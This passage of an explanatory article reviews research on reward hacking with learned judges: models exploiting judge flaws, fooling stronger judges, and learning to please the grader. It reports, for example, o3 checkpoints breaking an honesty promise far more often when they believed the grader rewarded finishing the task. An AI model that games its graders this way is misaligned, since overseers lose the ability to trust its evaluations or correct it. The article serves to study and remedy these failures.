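The local averages also depend on the answers used to estimate them. Training on the corrected scores changes those answers, so the developer has to keep re-estimating the averages. Even an up-to-date length correction leaves other biases in place. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) found that a model first exploits the flaw with the highest product of two rates, how often the model produces the flaw and how often the judge accepts it, and that blocking one flaw led the model to exploit another.

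Retraining a judge to reject known tricks has worked better, at least for a time. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which such retraining cut the average number of false passes during training from 655 to 42 over ten runs and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judges. But a new search found tricks that still fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time, so the gain might not survive longer training or a model that explores more.

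Training with more accurate judges has also improved models less than the judges' accuracy would suggest. In one case that Gupta and Joshi review, a checker that was far more accurate on a fixed set of answers improved the trained model by only 0.8 points.

### Models that learn to please the grader

A model might also learn to predict what the grader will reward and aim for that. This is harder to correct than a habit such as writing long answers, because the model can adapt when the grader changes. It is also hard to detect, because whenever the grader rewards good work, such a model behaves identically to one that aims to do the task well.

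Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether models follow the grader's preferences or the users' by changing what the models believed those preferences were. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents such as articles and memos. One copy learned that the grader preferred one coding style and users preferred another, and the second copy learned the opposite. They then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks. If each copy used the style it believed the grader preferred, the model was following the grader's preference over the users'.

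They first checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right target each time.

They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions more often sided with the grader over users and over OpenAI's leadership. Their choices between other parties changed much less.

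In another test, the model could finish a task only by breaking a promise of honesty to a supervisor. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, but much less honest when it believed the opposite. A developer who tested it only with a grader that rewarded honesty would have concluded that training had made it more honest.

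Training a model to cheat on tests had a similar effect. Højmark and colleagues compared the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b with a version trained to cheat. The original shifted its behaviour towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the version trained to cheat shifted by 86.

These results come from programming tasks and invented beliefs, and the o3 versions had not received the safety training given to released models. The results do not show how often released models behave this way. But if a model does tailor its behaviour to its grader, correcting the judge may improve that behaviour only where the model predicts that judge will grade it.

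### Comparing the remedies

The most direct evidence supports collecting fresh labels on the model's current outputs. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. Using the perfect checker for one update in ten was enough to restore most of the progress lost to errors such as the "Certainly" rule. Preventing the collapse caused by "python" required using it for every second update. In most cases, the model kept the rewarded habit but learned to combine it with correct answers.

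With 256 answers per update and 500 updates, checking every tenth update takes 12,800 labels, and checking every second update takes 64,000. Human reviewers could rarely provide that many, so this remedy is practical mainly where a slow but reliable automatic check exists, such as a larger set of software tests.

A smaller number of labels can show when to stop training or recalibrate the judge. Every 20 updates, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) compares the training judge's scores on held-out tasks with those of a stronger judge from another model family. A constant difference in strictness doesn't matter, but a widening gap suggests that the model is exploiting the training judge.

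A model can also learn to fool the stronger judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that when ordinary judges were used for training, the training judge's scores rose while a stronger judge's scores eventually fell. Training with judges that reasoned before scoring produced models that the stronger judge rated highly, but Gupta and Joshi report that these models had learned to fool the stronger judge too. Some of the labels should therefore come from people or from a different kind of check.

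There is less evidence for using several reward models. In the selection example, averaging two judges with independent biases would raise the expected quality of answers scoring 2 from 1 to 1.33. Averaging nine judges whose biases had a correlation of 0.39, the average error correlation that Kohli measured, would raise it only to 1.37. Gupta and Joshi's method for combining judges with correlated errors beat majority voting on most benchmarks, but they don't report testing it in training.

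Limiting how far the model may move from its starting point reduces exploitation, but also learning. In the selection example, if the limit is a penalty with weight β, the best possible trained model has an average quality and an average bias of 1/β each. Doubling β halves both, so half of the score is still bias. A limit is more useful when the model improves at its task early in training and learns to exploit the judge's flaws later, but the experiment by Wang and colleagues shows that it may learn to exploit some of them within the first hundred updates.
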